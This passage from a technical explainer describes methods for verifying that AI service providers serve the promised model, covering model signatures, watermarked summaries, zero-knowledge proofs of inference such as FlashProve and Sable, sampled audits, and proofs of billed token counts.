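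In the earlier toy model with two internal numbers, the logits for the four tokens were a, b, a + b and 2a − b. Almost all modern models also rescale their internal numbers to a fixed overall size just before the final layer. Suppose this forces a² + b² to equal 25. The logits (3, 4, 7, 2) are possible, since 9 + 16 = 25. The logits (3, 5, 8, 1) follow the same pattern of sums but are impossible, since 9 + 25 = 34. In a real model, the rescaling confines the logits to the surface of an ellipse with thousands of dimensions, and the final layers' weights determine its shape. To check an output, the auditor works backwards through the final layer and sees whether the result has the right size, without needing the prompt or the rest of the model. In tests on four open models, outputs were several orders of magnitude closer to the right ellipse than to any other.

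Outsiders would find this signature very hard to copy. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting enough outputs to work out GPT-3.5 Turbo's ellipse would cost over $150,000. They extrapolate that their program would take thousands of years to calculate the ellipse of a model with 70 billion weights. They suggest that a law could require providers to deposit their ellipses with a trusted third party. If a user sued over a harmful answer and the provider denied having produced it, the third party could check whether the answer came from the provider's model.

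The signature is less useful against a provider that substitutes models, because the provider knows its own final layer and can compute points on the ellipse without running the rest of the model. It could also compress all the earlier layers and still pass without faking points, since the ellipse depends only on the last layers. The check also needs log-probabilities, which few large providers offer.

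*Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) proposes a more sensitive signature based on the order in which a model ranks its tokens. Any change to the weights changes it completely. It is not yet known whether someone could forge individual outputs under either signature.

The other approach is to add a secret mark to the text. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* proposes marking the summaries that many services show in place of a model's full reasoning. Before launch, the auditor gets access to each model and uses a secret key to choose about 30% of its vocabulary. The auditor then trains a small add-on that makes the model favour those tokens when it writes a summary. To check the service later, the auditor needs only the published summary and the key. An unmarked 200-token summary would contain about 60 of the chosen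 tokens by chance. If genuine summaries average 100, one with 62 probably came from another model.

In tests on four open models with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, the scheme detected an average of 97.5% to 100% of substitutions, depending on the subject, with false alarms held at 1%. Shuffling sentences or deleting words hardly affected detection. Translating the summaries into another language and back reduced average detection on mathematics problems to 79%. A substitute trained to imitate marked summaries was harder to catch, and in the worst case it escaped detection 63% of the time.

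The scheme works only if the provider runs the auditor's add-on whenever it generates a summary. Even then, the mark is evidence only about the summary. A provider could generate the summary with the promised model and the answer with a cheaper one, and the auditor would not detect the substitution.

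## Zero-knowledge proofs about hidden weights

Unlike a mark on a summary, a zero-knowledge proof covers the answer itself. In the scheme that Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes, the provider commits to a model and then proves that each response came from it. There are four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, usually once per model.
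2. A customer sends a prompt and the provider answers it.
3. The provider runs the prompt and answer through the model again in one prefill pass and turns the record of that calculation into a proof.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the answer. **This step does not need the weights.**

Every proof concerns a public statement, which both sides know, and a private witness, which only the provider has. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) defines a statement with five parts: the commitment, the decoding rules, the prompt, the answer, and a random number that the customer picks. The decoding rules set the temperature, the maximum length and the tokens that end an answer. The witness is the weights. The statement is true if the committed weights, run on that prompt under those rules, give exactly that answer.

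The customer's random number matters when the temperature is above zero. The sampling seed is a hash of that number, the commitment, the prompt and the rules, so the provider can't try seeds until one gives a convenient answer. The provider could still refuse to answer until the customer sends a number that produces one. Solberg suggests that customers count refusals.

### Checking a matrix product without redoing it

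Most of the computation in a language model is matrix multiplication. The standard method for multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n³ multiplications. The sumcheck protocol lets a verifier confirm the result with far less computation.

Suppose that A holds the inputs to a layer, B holds its weights, and the provider claims that their product is C. Semicolons separate the rows:

A = [1 2; 3 4]  B = [5 6; 7 8]  C = [19 22; 43 50]

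The first step is to turn each matrix into a formula. With the rows and columns numbered 0 and 1, C becomes

C(x, y) = 19(1 − x)(1 − y) + 22(1 − x)y + 43x(1 − y) + 50xy

Setting x and y to 0 or 1 gives back the four entries. Any other values blend the entries, and changing even one entry changes the blend at almost every point. The verifier picks x and y at random, say x = 2 and y = 3, and gets 100.

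If C is correct, blending A's rows and B's columns in the same way must also lead to 100. A's rows blend into (5, 6) and B's columns into (8, 10), and 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 is indeed 100. To avoid working through these lists, which are thousands of numbers long in a real model, the verifier has the provider summarise them. The first list is 5 + k and the second is 8 + 2k, where k is the position, 0 or 1. The provider multiplies the two and sends the result:

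g(k) = (5 + k)(8 + 2k) = 2k² + 18k + 40

The verifier confirms that g(0) + g(1) = 40 + 60 = 100. It then picks a random k, say 4, and finds that g(4) = 144. It now needs only one blended value from each matrix, A(2, 4) = 9 and B(4, 3) = 16. Since 9 × 16 = 144, the check passes.

Suppose the provider changes the 50 in C to 51. The blend at (2, 3) becomes 106, so the provider needs a polynomial whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 106, and the true g no longer works. The provider could send 2k² + 18k + 43, but at k = 4 this gives 147 instead of 144. Two different quadratics agree at two points at most, so a provider that doesn't know k in advance can pass the check only if k happens to be one of those points. Sable draws these random numbers from about 2^124 possible values, which makes the chance negligible.

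Larger matrices need more rounds of the same kind, one for each doubling of the lists' length, so lists of 4,096 numbers take 12 rounds.

In a real proof, the verifier has none of the three matrices. The value for C comes from the check on the next step, and the value for A becomes a claim about the layer before, so the checks run backward from the answer to the prompt. The value for B must agree with the commitment. A plain SHA-256 hash of the weights file does not work here because checking it requires the whole file, so these systems use commitments that let the provider prove a single blended value.

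Some steps, such as the exponentials in softmax, are not sums and products. The provider replaces them with a published table and proves that every entry it used is in the table. A method called LogUp does this with fractions. If the provider looked up entries 2, 2 and 5, then

1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5) = 2/(Z − 2) + 1/(Z − 5)

The left side lists the lookups, and the right side counts how often the provider used each table entry. If the table has no entry 9, a lookup of 9 adds a term on the left that nothing on the right can match, so the two sides differ at almost any random Z.

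The provider can generate each random number itself by hashing everything it has written so far, so the verifier doesn't have to be online. The provider can't know a number before it has fixed the message that the number is used to test. The resulting proof is a file that anyone can check at any time.

The values in the example still reveal information about the weights. Four values like B(4, 3) = 16 would usually be enough to work out B. A zero-knowledge proof masks these values with random numbers.

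### From 13 billion weights to 400 billion

Proofs of inference have historically needed many orders of magnitude more computation than the inference itself, according to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a summary from the research organisation FAR.AI. It also reports that researchers have been reducing this overhead over the past two years.

According to Solberg, in 2024 the zkLLM system proved a pass through models with up to 13 billion weights in under 15 minutes. It used sumcheck for the matrices, table lookups for most other steps and a separate protocol for attention. Another system, zkGPT, took about 22 seconds on an ordinary processor to prove a pass through GPT-2, a far smaller model. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* cites a 2025 preprint that reports a proving time of 150 seconds per token for an 8-billion-weight Llama model on one processor core, but notes that the preprint doesn't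 describe the experiment.

Other work aims to make proofs smaller and easier to check. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) converts a DeepSeek model into a form whose proofs have a constant size, by building proofs on top of other proofs. *Verifiable AI Inference*, a survey by dcolley (2026), lists NanoZK, a system that verifies a layer in 24 milliseconds, with proofs about 70 times smaller than those of the older tool EZKL. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh et al., 2026) aims to prove a reply from end to end, including every token the model generates.

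Anthropic published FlashProve on November 2, 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*). They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weights model with 400 billion weights, about 30 times as many as the largest model tested with zkLLM.

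The comparison somewhat favors FlashProve, because Maverick uses only about 17 billion of its weights for any one token, and those mostly determine how much computation a proof takes. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to this and two other design choices: the provider proves many finished requests together, and it feeds the weights to the GPU from the computer's main memory, so a single 80-gigabyte GPU is enough.

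On one H100, FlashProve proved 24 requests together at 111 tokens per second, taking about 221 seconds per batch. It proved a single request at only 17 tokens per second, so a full-length one would take about a minute. Batches of 64 reached 123 tokens per second but were unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

The customer downloads a 6.5-megabyte commitment once and an 18.8-megabyte proof for each request. Checking a proof takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop should be able to do it.

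Pogorelec puts the GPU time for proving at about 72 times that of running the model with vLLM on eight H100s, and at about 94 times under the heaviest load. Song gives nearly the same range but describes the baseline as prefill, which Karvonen and colleagues estimate is three to five times as fast as token-by-token generation. If the baseline is prefill, proving an answer would take perhaps 15 to 30 times as much GPU time as generating it. Even then, a provider that proved every answer would need many times its present number of GPUs.

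### Which tokens a FlashProve proof covers

The speed of 111 tokens per second is calculated from all the text that goes through the model, but a proof doesn't check most of that text. Solberg, who built a rival system, writes that by default a FlashProve proof checks only the token that follows the text. The proof shows that the committed model, given that text, would have ranked this token highest. A batch of 24 requests takes 221 seconds, so the provider gets one checked token about every nine seconds.

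The rest of the text is only input, and it could come from a newspaper article or another model. Activation fingerprints have the same weakness. Certifying a 200-token answer would take 200 proofs, totaling nearly four gigabytes if each were full size.

An optional setting checks whether every token of a stored reply meets a looser standard than being the model's first choice. This is much closer to what a customer wants. The more often a substitute model's tokens also meet that standard, the more cheating the check would let through.

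FlashProve does not check random sampling under either setting, so it can't show that the provider drew its tokens with the promised temperature and seed. It also accepts an answer that the provider cut short. If the model wrote "These drugs are safe together unless you have kidney disease", the provider could stop after "together" and the proof for the shorter text would still be valid.

The text is limited to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. That excludes most work with long documents, and also models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. The start-up Attestable, which announced $20 million in funding in August 2026, advertises a window of about 16,000 tokens. noze quotes the start-up's claim to have solved "practical zero-knowledge proofs", but its benchmarks come from an early version.

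FlashProve's tests used weights from a 4-bit copy of Maverick released by a third party. A valid proof would therefore show that the 4-bit copy favoured a given token, even if the customer had paid for the 16-bit original.

Anthropic and its partners also used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge. Completeness means that the verifier accepts honest proofs, and soundness means that a dishonest provider has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted.

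One verifier is written in Lean, with a proof that it accepts only statements covered by the soundness theorem. It is slow, so customers would normally use a second verifier written in C++. The two agreed on every test proof, which is good evidence that the C++ version is correct but doesn't rule out a bug in it. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code may not match exactly. Someone still has to read the Lean statements and judge whether they express the right claims.

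Nobody has formally verified the program that makes the proofs. A bug in it would mainly hurt the provider, because it could make honest proofs fail or leak the weights that the proof is supposed to hide. Customers are less exposed, because soundness holds whatever program the provider runs.

FlashProve is a research prototype. Neither Anthropic nor any other lab plans to deploy it, according to a Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026). The researchers suggest uses beyond checking a chatbot's supplier. For example, a software developer could attach a proof that a leading cybersecurity model has reviewed some code.

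### Sable covers the whole answer but exposes the weights

Sable, also published in November 2026, proves much more about each answer. It checks every generated token, the random draw that selected it and the rule for stopping, so a provider can't shorten an answer unnoticed. The proof is exact to the last bit. Solberg tested it on three open models from Alibaba's Qwen family, with texts of up to 16,384 tokens.

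For Qwen2.5-32B, proving a 4,096-token text took 92.5 seconds on one GPU and would cost about 6.4 cents at public prices. The proof took 41 to 50 times as long as running the same text through Solberg's own serving program. Per weight and token, Sable is 40 to 64 times faster than zkLLM was, though it runs on newer hardware.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights (about 17 billion per token) | 32 billion weights |
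| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Tokens checked | One, or all by a looser standard | All generated tokens |
| Checks random sampling | No | Yes |
| Detects a shortened answer | No | Yes |
| Size of proof | 19 MB | 111–500 MB |
| Time to verify | 17–21 seconds | 19–56 seconds |
| Keeps weights secret | Yes | No |

Sable is unsuitable for closed models, as the last row shows. It encodes the weights with redundancy to make tampering easy to detect, and every proof reveals some of the encoded numbers. A toy version with two weights, 3 and 5, would store the values of the line 3 + 5x at x = 1, 2, 3 and 4, which are 8, 13, 18 and 23. Anyone who sees two of these values can work out the line and therefore both weights.

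Sable does the same with blocks of about eight million weights. It stores each block as twice as many numbers, and any half of them determine the rest. Each proof reveals 153 randomly chosen groups of four. After T proofs, an observer will have seen on average this share of the block:

1 − e^(−153T / 2^22)

The share reaches one half after about 19,000 proofs, and the observer can then calculate every weight. A provider that used Sable for a closed model would in effect be publishing the model's weights. Solberg plans to add zero-knowledge layers, which would hide the weights and shrink the proof, but has built only parts of them.

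Sable could also help users of open models who can't replay answers themselves. Many can't run a model the size of Kimi K3, but one processor core can check a Sable proof. The check also needs no threshold, so a careful host has no tolerance to exploit. However, the host would have to cooperate, and nobody has tried Sable on a model nearly as large as Kimi K3.

### Integers in the proof, floating point on the server

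Both systems prove inference for a version of the model that uses integer arithmetic, whereas commercial services run theirs in floating point. A proof needs a calculation with exactly one right answer, but floating-point results vary with the batch and the GPU.

The whole numbers in a proof also wrap around at a large prime, as a clock does at 12. Sable's prime is 2,130,706,433, so a sum of 7 and a sum of 2,130,706,440 look the same. A dishonest provider could exploit this to alter the calculation and still pass. Sable prevents this by rounding inputs and weights to 8 bits before multiplying them, which keeps even a sum of 32,768 products below 537 million, well below the prime.

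That rounding changes the model. On Wikipedia text, FlashProve's integer version and the 16-bit model ranked different tokens first at 6.8% of positions in one set and 9.4% in another. For Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. Test scores changed much less. Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems. Solberg published no such test for Qwen2.5-32B, and FlashProve's developers ran none.

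Small differences add up over an answer. Suppose a provider generates answers with the ordinary 16-bit model at temperature zero, then tries to prove that the integer version would have picked every token. If the two versions disagree at 6.8% of positions, independently of each other, every token will match in about 24% of 20-token answers and in less than 0.1% of 100-token answers. Models' predictions are usually more confident on their own text than on a Wikipedia article, so the real odds should be better. Even so, an honest provider would often be unable to prove a long answer.

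The provider could serve customers the integer version instead of the 16-bit model. The proof would then describe exactly what they received, but the provider would have to give up its usual serving software and accept the loss of quality. It would also need to repeat its safety tests, because results for the 16-bit model might not hold for the integer one.

Alternatively, the provider could keep its floating-point service and prove a looser claim, such as that each token was among the integer version's likely choices. This brings back the tolerance that exact proofs were meant to remove. Song proposes committing to the floating-point model itself and proving a random sample of its operations, each to within a permitted rounding error.

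Song also points out that failed proofs can leak information about the model's hidden internal values, because agreement between the integer and floating-point versions depends on those values. An observer who sees which answers arrive without a proof learns a little each time, and can learn a good deal over many queries.

A related difficulty is that Sable can't produce a proof if a number inside the calculation grows beyond its permitted range. With an open model, the customer can confirm that this happened by running the integer version, but with a closed model, the customer couldn't tell an honest failure from a provider avoiding the check.

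### What the commitment settles

A valid proof does not show that the committed weights are the advertised ones, because the company that sold model B as Heron could have committed to B. Sable's security depends on customers getting the commitment from a public register and never from the server that answers them. Recomputing the register's entry requires the weights, which anyone can download for an open model but only the developer and those it trusts can access for a closed one.

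South, Camuto and colleagues (2024) showed that a developer can link benchmark scores to the commitment by proving that the hidden weights produced them. An outside evaluator's safety tests need some other link to the committed weights. A proof of a score or an answer does not show how much computation the provider did.

A commitment does establish consistency. If everyone checks proofs against the same published commitment, a provider that proves every answer can't give reviewers one model and ordinary customers another. The hospital that validated its system in March could confirm in April that the commitment was unchanged and that new answers came with valid proofs. These proofs would rule out a change in the weights, apart from a negligible chance of forgery, whereas statistical tests can only make a change look unlikely.

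That assurance depends on the commitment staying the same, but a FlashProve commitment covers at most 688,127 batches, or some 16 million requests at 24 per batch. Proving that many would take one GPU almost five years, but 1,000 GPUs could do it in less than two days. The provider would then need a new commitment, which takes about 39 minutes to make. Because commitments of this kind include fresh random numbers, the new one would look unrelated to the old one even if the weights were identical, so customers would need a further proof that the weights had not changed.

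Hidden prompts are another weak point. Solberg requires the customer to see the model's full input, including anything the provider added, and a proof about a longer, partly hidden text fails the check. Many commercial services would object to this. But a provider that could freely choose a secret part of the input could insert an instruction to repeat a given passage word for word. The committed model would then have produced the answer, even though another model had composed it. The provider therefore has to commit to its hidden prompts as well as its weights.

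A company that runs several models would publish a commitment for each. When Anthropic's service passed a request from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, for example, a proof could have shown the customer that Opus 4.8 wrote the answer. It would not have shown whether the request met Anthropic's conditions for switching, unless the proof also covered the classifier that made the decision.

Proofs can also become more informative with time. Suppose Heron's customers keep their proofs, and a court later orders the company selling Heron to hand over the committed weights. An expert could establish that the weights are model B, and every saved proof would then be evidence that its owner had received an answer from B.

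## Proving a random sample of answers

A provider can avoid most of the computing that proofs require by proving only a few answers, as long as it can't tell in advance which ones. If a proof takes 100 times as much computing as the answer, proving one answer in 10,000 adds about 1% to the computing needed to answer. The provider records how it produced each answer and sends the customer a commitment to that record along with the answer. It learns whether it has to prove the answer only afterward, when it is too late to change the record. A refusal has to count as a failed audit, because otherwise a cheating provider could refuse to prove any answer it had faked.

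### IMMACULATE: a replay that the provider runs and proves

IMMACULATE, which Guo and colleagues published in February 2026, applies this idea to closed models:

1. The provider publishes a hash of its model at full precision.
2. For each request, the server runs the model at its normal, lower precision. It records the logits wherever the model makes a discrete choice, such as picking a token, and sends the customer the answer, the token count and a commitment to the recorded logits.
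3. An auditor sends requests that look like any customer's. Once an answer arrives, the auditor reveals their identity and demands a proof.
4. The provider reruns the request with the full-precision model, forcing it to follow the recorded choices, and measures how far the recorded logits are from the full-precision ones at each step. It proves that it did this correctly and that the answer and token count follow from the recorded choices.
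5. The auditor compares the distances with a threshold. **This step does not need the weights.**

This is much like the replay in Token-DiFR, except that the provider carries it out and proves the result. Guo and colleagues call the collected distances the logit distance distribution. Their main measure is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two sets of probabilities:

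TV = ½ Σ |p_i − q_i|

Suppose the full-precision model gives "sunny", "warm" and "windy" probabilities of 61%, 34% and 5%, while the server's recorded logits imply 50%, 45% and 5%. The distance is half of 0.11 + 0.11 + 0, or 0.11. Distances this large were rare when the server ran Llama 3 70B honestly:

| What the server ran | Share of tokens with a distance above 0.1 |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B at 16 bits | 0.017% |
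| Llama 3 70B at 8 bits | 1.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11% |

The auditor flags an answer if too many of its tokens are far from the full-precision model. With the threshold set so that fewer than one honest answer in 100,000 should be flagged, the test caught 42–99% of answers from a smaller model but only 1.3–10.3% of answers from an 8-bit copy. Guo and colleagues extrapolated the false alarm rate by fitting a statistical model to the most extreme honest scores, because their experiments covered only a few thousand answers and produced no false alarms.

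An outsider without the weights can't run the model to set the threshold, so in this design the provider runs both the model it claims to serve and the compressed version it promises not to use. It runs them on a prescribed set of prompts inside secure hardware.

Recording and committing to the logits slowed the server by 0.3–1.0%. To prove an answer, the prototype reran the model inside a trusted execution environment on an ordinary processor instead of producing a zero-knowledge proof, so an auditor using this version has to trust the processor's maker. The rerun took 400 to 900 times as long as generating the original answer on GPUs, but this matters little if the provider proves fewer than one answer in 100,000, as Guo and colleagues expect.

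They also suggest a smaller record. If the sampler draws from the 20 most likely tokens, the server can save that list and discard the logits. The proof then measures how much the full-precision logits would have to change to produce the same list. As they describe it, this shorter check covers the list but not the draw from it. The trick that defeats activation fingerprints could therefore work here too, because most tokens written by a small model would probably be on the lists that the promised model produces for the same text. Recording the full logits is safer because each token must follow from them and the seed.

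### How many audits it takes

Suppose that a provider cheats on a share α of requests and that an audit of a cheated answer detects the cheating with probability d. As with queries to a service, N random audits all miss with probability (1 − αd)^N. To keep the chance of escape down to η, the auditor needs

N = log η / log(1 − αd)

With cheating on 10% of requests, a 1% chance of detection per cheated answer and a 5% chance of escape, this is log 0.05 / log 0.999, or about 3,000 audits. The total number of requests doesn't matter, so 3,000 is enough even for a service that handles billions. If the provider cheats on only 1% of requests, the auditor needs about 30,000. Swapping in a smaller model is easier to detect than 8-bit computation, so it takes fewer audits:

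| Requests cheated on | Chance of detecting a cheated answer | Audits for a 95% chance of catching the provider |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 1% | 29,956 |
| 10% | 42% | 70 |
| 1% | 42% | 712 |

The formula ignores false alarms, in which an honest answer fails the audit. To allow for them, Guo and colleagues suggest auditing 3,000 answers a day and rejecting the provider if at least four fail that day. If each audit of a cheated answer has a 1% chance of detecting it, a provider that cheated on 10% of requests would have about a 35% chance of being rejected on any given day and would almost certainly be rejected within a month. A provider that cheated on 1% of requests would have only about a 1% chance of being rejected within a month, because four detections would rarely fall on the same day. The auditor could fix this by pooling the month's 90,000 results. Rejecting the provider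 for five or more failures in the month would then catch cheating on 1% of requests 97% of the time and wrongly reject an honest provider about 0.2% of the time.

All these figures hold only if the provider cheats auditors as often as it cheats everyone else. Guo and colleagues assume that the provider can't tell auditors' requests from ordinary ones, but their own experiments used three public sets of test questions, which a provider could recognise. Each audit also reveals to the provider that the account belongs to an auditor, so an auditor who runs thousands of audits a day needs a steady supply of new accounts. Customers could avoid both problems by auditing a random selection of the answers they have already received, since every answer comes with a commitment.

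### Proving only part of an answer

Sampling can also reduce the computation each proof requires. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) divides the model's calculation into chunks, about two per layer. The provider commits to the numbers passed between chunks, then proves a few randomly chosen chunks, along with the ones that process the prompt and produce the answer.

In a run of Llama 2 70B limited to eight tokens, the provider proved five of 163 chunks in 1,259 seconds, not counting the much longer time the model took to run in integer arithmetic. Checking the proof took 46 seconds and did not require the weights. Three of the five chunks were picked at random from the 161 in the middle, so a single false chunk there had a 3/161 chance of being picked, or 1.9%. A 95% chance of finding it would require 160 separate audits.

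Because so few chunks are checked, a provider that draws them itself could cheat. If it drew them by hashing, it could make up one of the intermediate results, see which chunks the hash picks, and try again if those chunks would expose the fake. Lim and Yong measured 12.5 milliseconds per attempt on the small model GPT-2, and in the Llama 2 70B set-up the provider would rarely need a second attempt. They therefore want the random number to come from an auditor or a public source after the provider has committed, with only one commitment allowed per request. FlashProve can safely let the provider generate its own random numbers by hashing, because cheating there would take an astronomical number of attempts.

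Their prototype does not hide the weights, so it is not yet suitable for closed models.

### Lightweight proofs along random paths

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, March 2026) describes a method that doesn't require a full proof of any part of the calculation. The provider commits to the model's weights in advance, then commits to every activation in the calculation of each answer. Both commitments use Merkle trees, which combine many hashes into one and let the provider later reveal a single entry with a short proof that it belongs to the tree.

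The verifier picks one of the final activations at random. The provider reveals it, the activations that feed into it and the weights that connect them, and the verifier recomputes it. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3 and the weights are 0.5 and −0.2, the sum is 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so a recorded value of 0.9 would fail the check. The verifier then picks one of the inputs at random, checks it the same way, and continues back to the prompt.

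Anchuri and colleagues first considered checking activations scattered at random through the model. They rejected this because two models often differ mainly in their later layers, so many scattered checks would pass. A path always includes the later layers and ends at the prompt, which the provider can't change.

They compared their method with zkLLM on Llama 2 7B:

| | Random path | zkLLM |
|---|---|---|
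| Time to prove | About 6 milliseconds to commit, plus a fraction of a millisecond per opening | 388 seconds |
| Time to verify | 12 milliseconds | 2.4 seconds |
| Size of proof | 3.4 MB | 0.18 MB |
| Steps checked | One path | All |
| Keeps weights secret | No | Yes |

The method is faster because it checks far less. It also exposes a closed model's weights. Many layers in Llama 2 7B produce 4,096 activations at each position, and each proof reveals all the weights used to compute one of those activations. After about 2,800 random proofs, an observer would have seen half the weights in such a layer. A verifier who chose the paths instead of drawing them at random could collect all of the layer's weights in 4,096 proofs. The provider must also publish the architecture, and the revealed activations could leak information about hidden prompts or reasoning.

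A natural fix is to prove in zero knowledge that the path is correct, without revealing its numbers. Anchuri and colleagues expect this to take much less computation than proving the whole calculation, but they have not built it.

They rely on an assumption called trace separation rather than on cryptographic soundness. The assumption is that if two models give sufficiently different outputs, their activations will also differ enough for a random path to reveal the difference. They tested this on the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B, whose activations differed in every block, slightly at the start and much more at the end. They also tried to forge activations that would fit both the promised model's weights and a false answer, but no forgery came close to fitting both across 3.5 million paths.

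A cheat might still succeed with a better forgery that confines the false calculation to a single activation out of 4,096. One random path would then have at most a 1 in 4,096 chance of hitting that activation, so the verifier would need more than 12,000 paths for a 95% chance. Anchuri and colleagues leave security against arbitrary forgeries of a language model's answers as an open problem. They also leave quantized models for later work, although these compressed copies are among the most likely substitutes and their activations would be close to the original's.

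### FlashProve-Next and native floating point

Song's FlashProve-Next (November 2026) is meant to prove closed models' answers without revealing the weights, even when the answers are computed in floating point, as on commercial servers. The server records the inputs and outputs of each operation as it runs. After the answer is finished, the provider commits to the records and proves a random sample of operations and token choices.

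For each sampled operation, the proof recalculates the output from the recorded inputs and checks that the recorded output matches it to within a permitted rounding error. Each check starts from the server's recorded inputs, so rounding errors do not build up from one operation to the next. This avoids the main problem with FlashProve and Sable, whose integer versions of a model diverge from the one customers use.

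The permitted error has to match the provider's software. With a default setting in PyTorch, a widely used AI library, three quarters of the results in one set of long matrix multiplications on Qwen3-0.6B fell outside the permitted range, by a factor of up to 31, so an honest provider would have failed the check. Turning the setting off and computing the final logits at higher precision slowed the server by 1–3%. In later tests on five models, none of the 1.85 million honestly computed blocks of matrix multiplications failed.

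Song has run different amounts of the system on different models:

| Model | What ran | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | A proof of a whole answer with 153 random checks | 570 seconds to produce, 8 MB, 11 seconds to verify |
| Qwen3-4B | A proof of a whole answer with 6 random checks | 273 seconds to produce, 8 MB, 7 seconds to verify |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | One component, with the weights it used made public | 1.5 seconds to prove, but not linked to the answer served |

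So far, only the proof for the smallest model, with 0.6 billion weights, has included enough checks to give a strong guarantee. The test on the 4-billion-weight model checked only two token choices, so it would have a one-in-four chance of missing an answer with half its tokens replaced. In a separate test on the smallest model, the verifier rejected all 13 attempts to cheat, including altered weights, 4-bit weights, skipped layers and a changed system prompt.

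These times come from a faster, redesigned version of the prover. Song has a mathematical argument that the original version keeps the weights secret, but not yet a complete one for the new version, which matters for a closed model because its weights must stay secret. The new version used 100 gigabytes of ordinary memory even for the smallest model. The work on hiding which type of architecture a provider uses is also unfinished.

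Proving an answer from Qwen3-0.6B took about 103 times as long as generating it. Song therefore proposes that providers commit to every answer but prove no more than 1% of them. At 1%, a provider would still use about as much computing on proofs as on answers.

### What the thresholds tolerate

By default, Song's guarantee applies only when at least half the work of reading the prompt, half the work of writing the answer, or half the token choices are wrong. The scheme counts work on the prompt and the answer separately because cheating on a short answer could otherwise go undetected when the prompt is long. With a 10,000-token prompt and a 500-token answer, writing the answer accounts for only about 5% of the computation.

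The common ways of saving money exceed even a threshold of one half. On Qwen3-0.6B, using another model or compressing the weights to 4 or 8 bits made all of the computation count as bad. This is partly because Song counts an operation as bad if one of the steps it closely depends on is bad.

The number of checks needed depends on who generates the random number. If an auditor does, 51 checks of each kind are enough, or 153 in total. If the provider generates it by hashing, it can retry for a more favorable draw, so each kind needs 105 checks, or 315 in total. Lowering the thresholds from 50% to 10% raises that total to 2,073, and the proof then takes about 6.6 times as much work.

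Song warns that a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every answer and stay within the rules. The checks would usually catch this, though, because every sampled token has to pass. A provider that replaced 10% of tokens would pass 105 checks only about once in 64,000 tries. But a provider that controlled the random draw could keep retrying until it passed, which is another reason to have an outsider supply the random number.

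A provider can skip some of the computation and still pass every check. When a model reads a long text, the provider could skip earlier words that barely affect the next token, because the change is no larger than ordinary rounding. For texts of about 32,000 tokens, Song found that a provider that knew exactly which words to skip could save roughly a third of the computation, even with an extra check designed to limit this. A provider could also replace its results for the prompt with zeros above a certain layer, since later steps would be consistent with those zeros. Song estimates that this could save about 70% of the work of reading a prompt but rules it out of scope as an exotic attack. Nobody has measured how much this substitution would harm the answers.

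### Proving the bill

Proofs can also cover the token count, which matters most when a provider charges for reasoning that the customer can't see. In *Token Inflation*, Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) conclude that audits can't verify hidden token usage with evidence the provider controls, and that reliable billing needs hardware attestation, cryptographic proofs or re-execution by a third party.

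In IMMACULATE, the provider has to prove that the number of tokens it bills for matches the number its model generated. A provider that used 1,000 reasoning tokens but billed for 2,000 would have to invent the other 1,000. Guo and colleagues argue that this amounts to running a different model, so the same audit should expose it. They did not test this.

*Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a broader system called TokenProv, designed for AI agents that make many model calls through a broker, a company that passes each call to a provider. A broker can produce a false bill even from genuine receipts. Suppose an agent makes one call that costs $3 and another that costs $1. The broker could submit the $3 receipt twice, leave out the $1 receipt and charge $6 instead of $4, and each receipt would still be valid and the sum correct.

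TokenProv prevents this by having the broker and provider both sign a record when the provider accepts a call. An auditor then matches every accepted call with exactly one receipt. Each receipt contains a commitment to the data needed to prove the token counts, including tokens from hidden reasoning and text reused from a cache. The auditor calculates the charge from those counts and a price list fixed before the call.

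The provider can wait until an audit to produce the proofs. In a test with eight calls, this cut the delay during normal service from 1.20 seconds to 8.65 milliseconds. The proofs in that test were limited in scope, so the result doesn't show how much work it would take to prove a large model's full calculation. Du and colleagues also tested a version in which the provider only signs its receipts. It had little effect on speed, but a signature can't show that the provider counted honestly.

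A provider can inflate the bill even when the token count is correct. It could write a hidden prompt that tells the model to reason at great length, and the model would actually produce all those tokens. It could also generate several answers with different seeds and keep the longest. In IMMACULATE the server picks the seed, and Song explicitly excludes a provider that keeps trying different values of its own random number.

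### What a sample leaves unproved

A random sample can show that a provider isn't cheating on a large share of its answers, but it offers little assurance to someone who depends on one particular answer. If a service handles a billion requests a day and an auditor checks 3,000, each answer has a three-in-a-million chance of being audited. Even if an answer is audited and passes, the customer learns almost nothing about whether it came from the full model, because answers from an 8-bit copy passed about 90–99% of the time in Guo and colleagues' tests.

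Sampling within an answer has a similar weakness. Suppose a provider deletes the word "not" from medical advice, making one token in a 200-token answer wrong. With 51 random checks of token choices, FlashProve-Next would have about a 23% chance of sampling that token.

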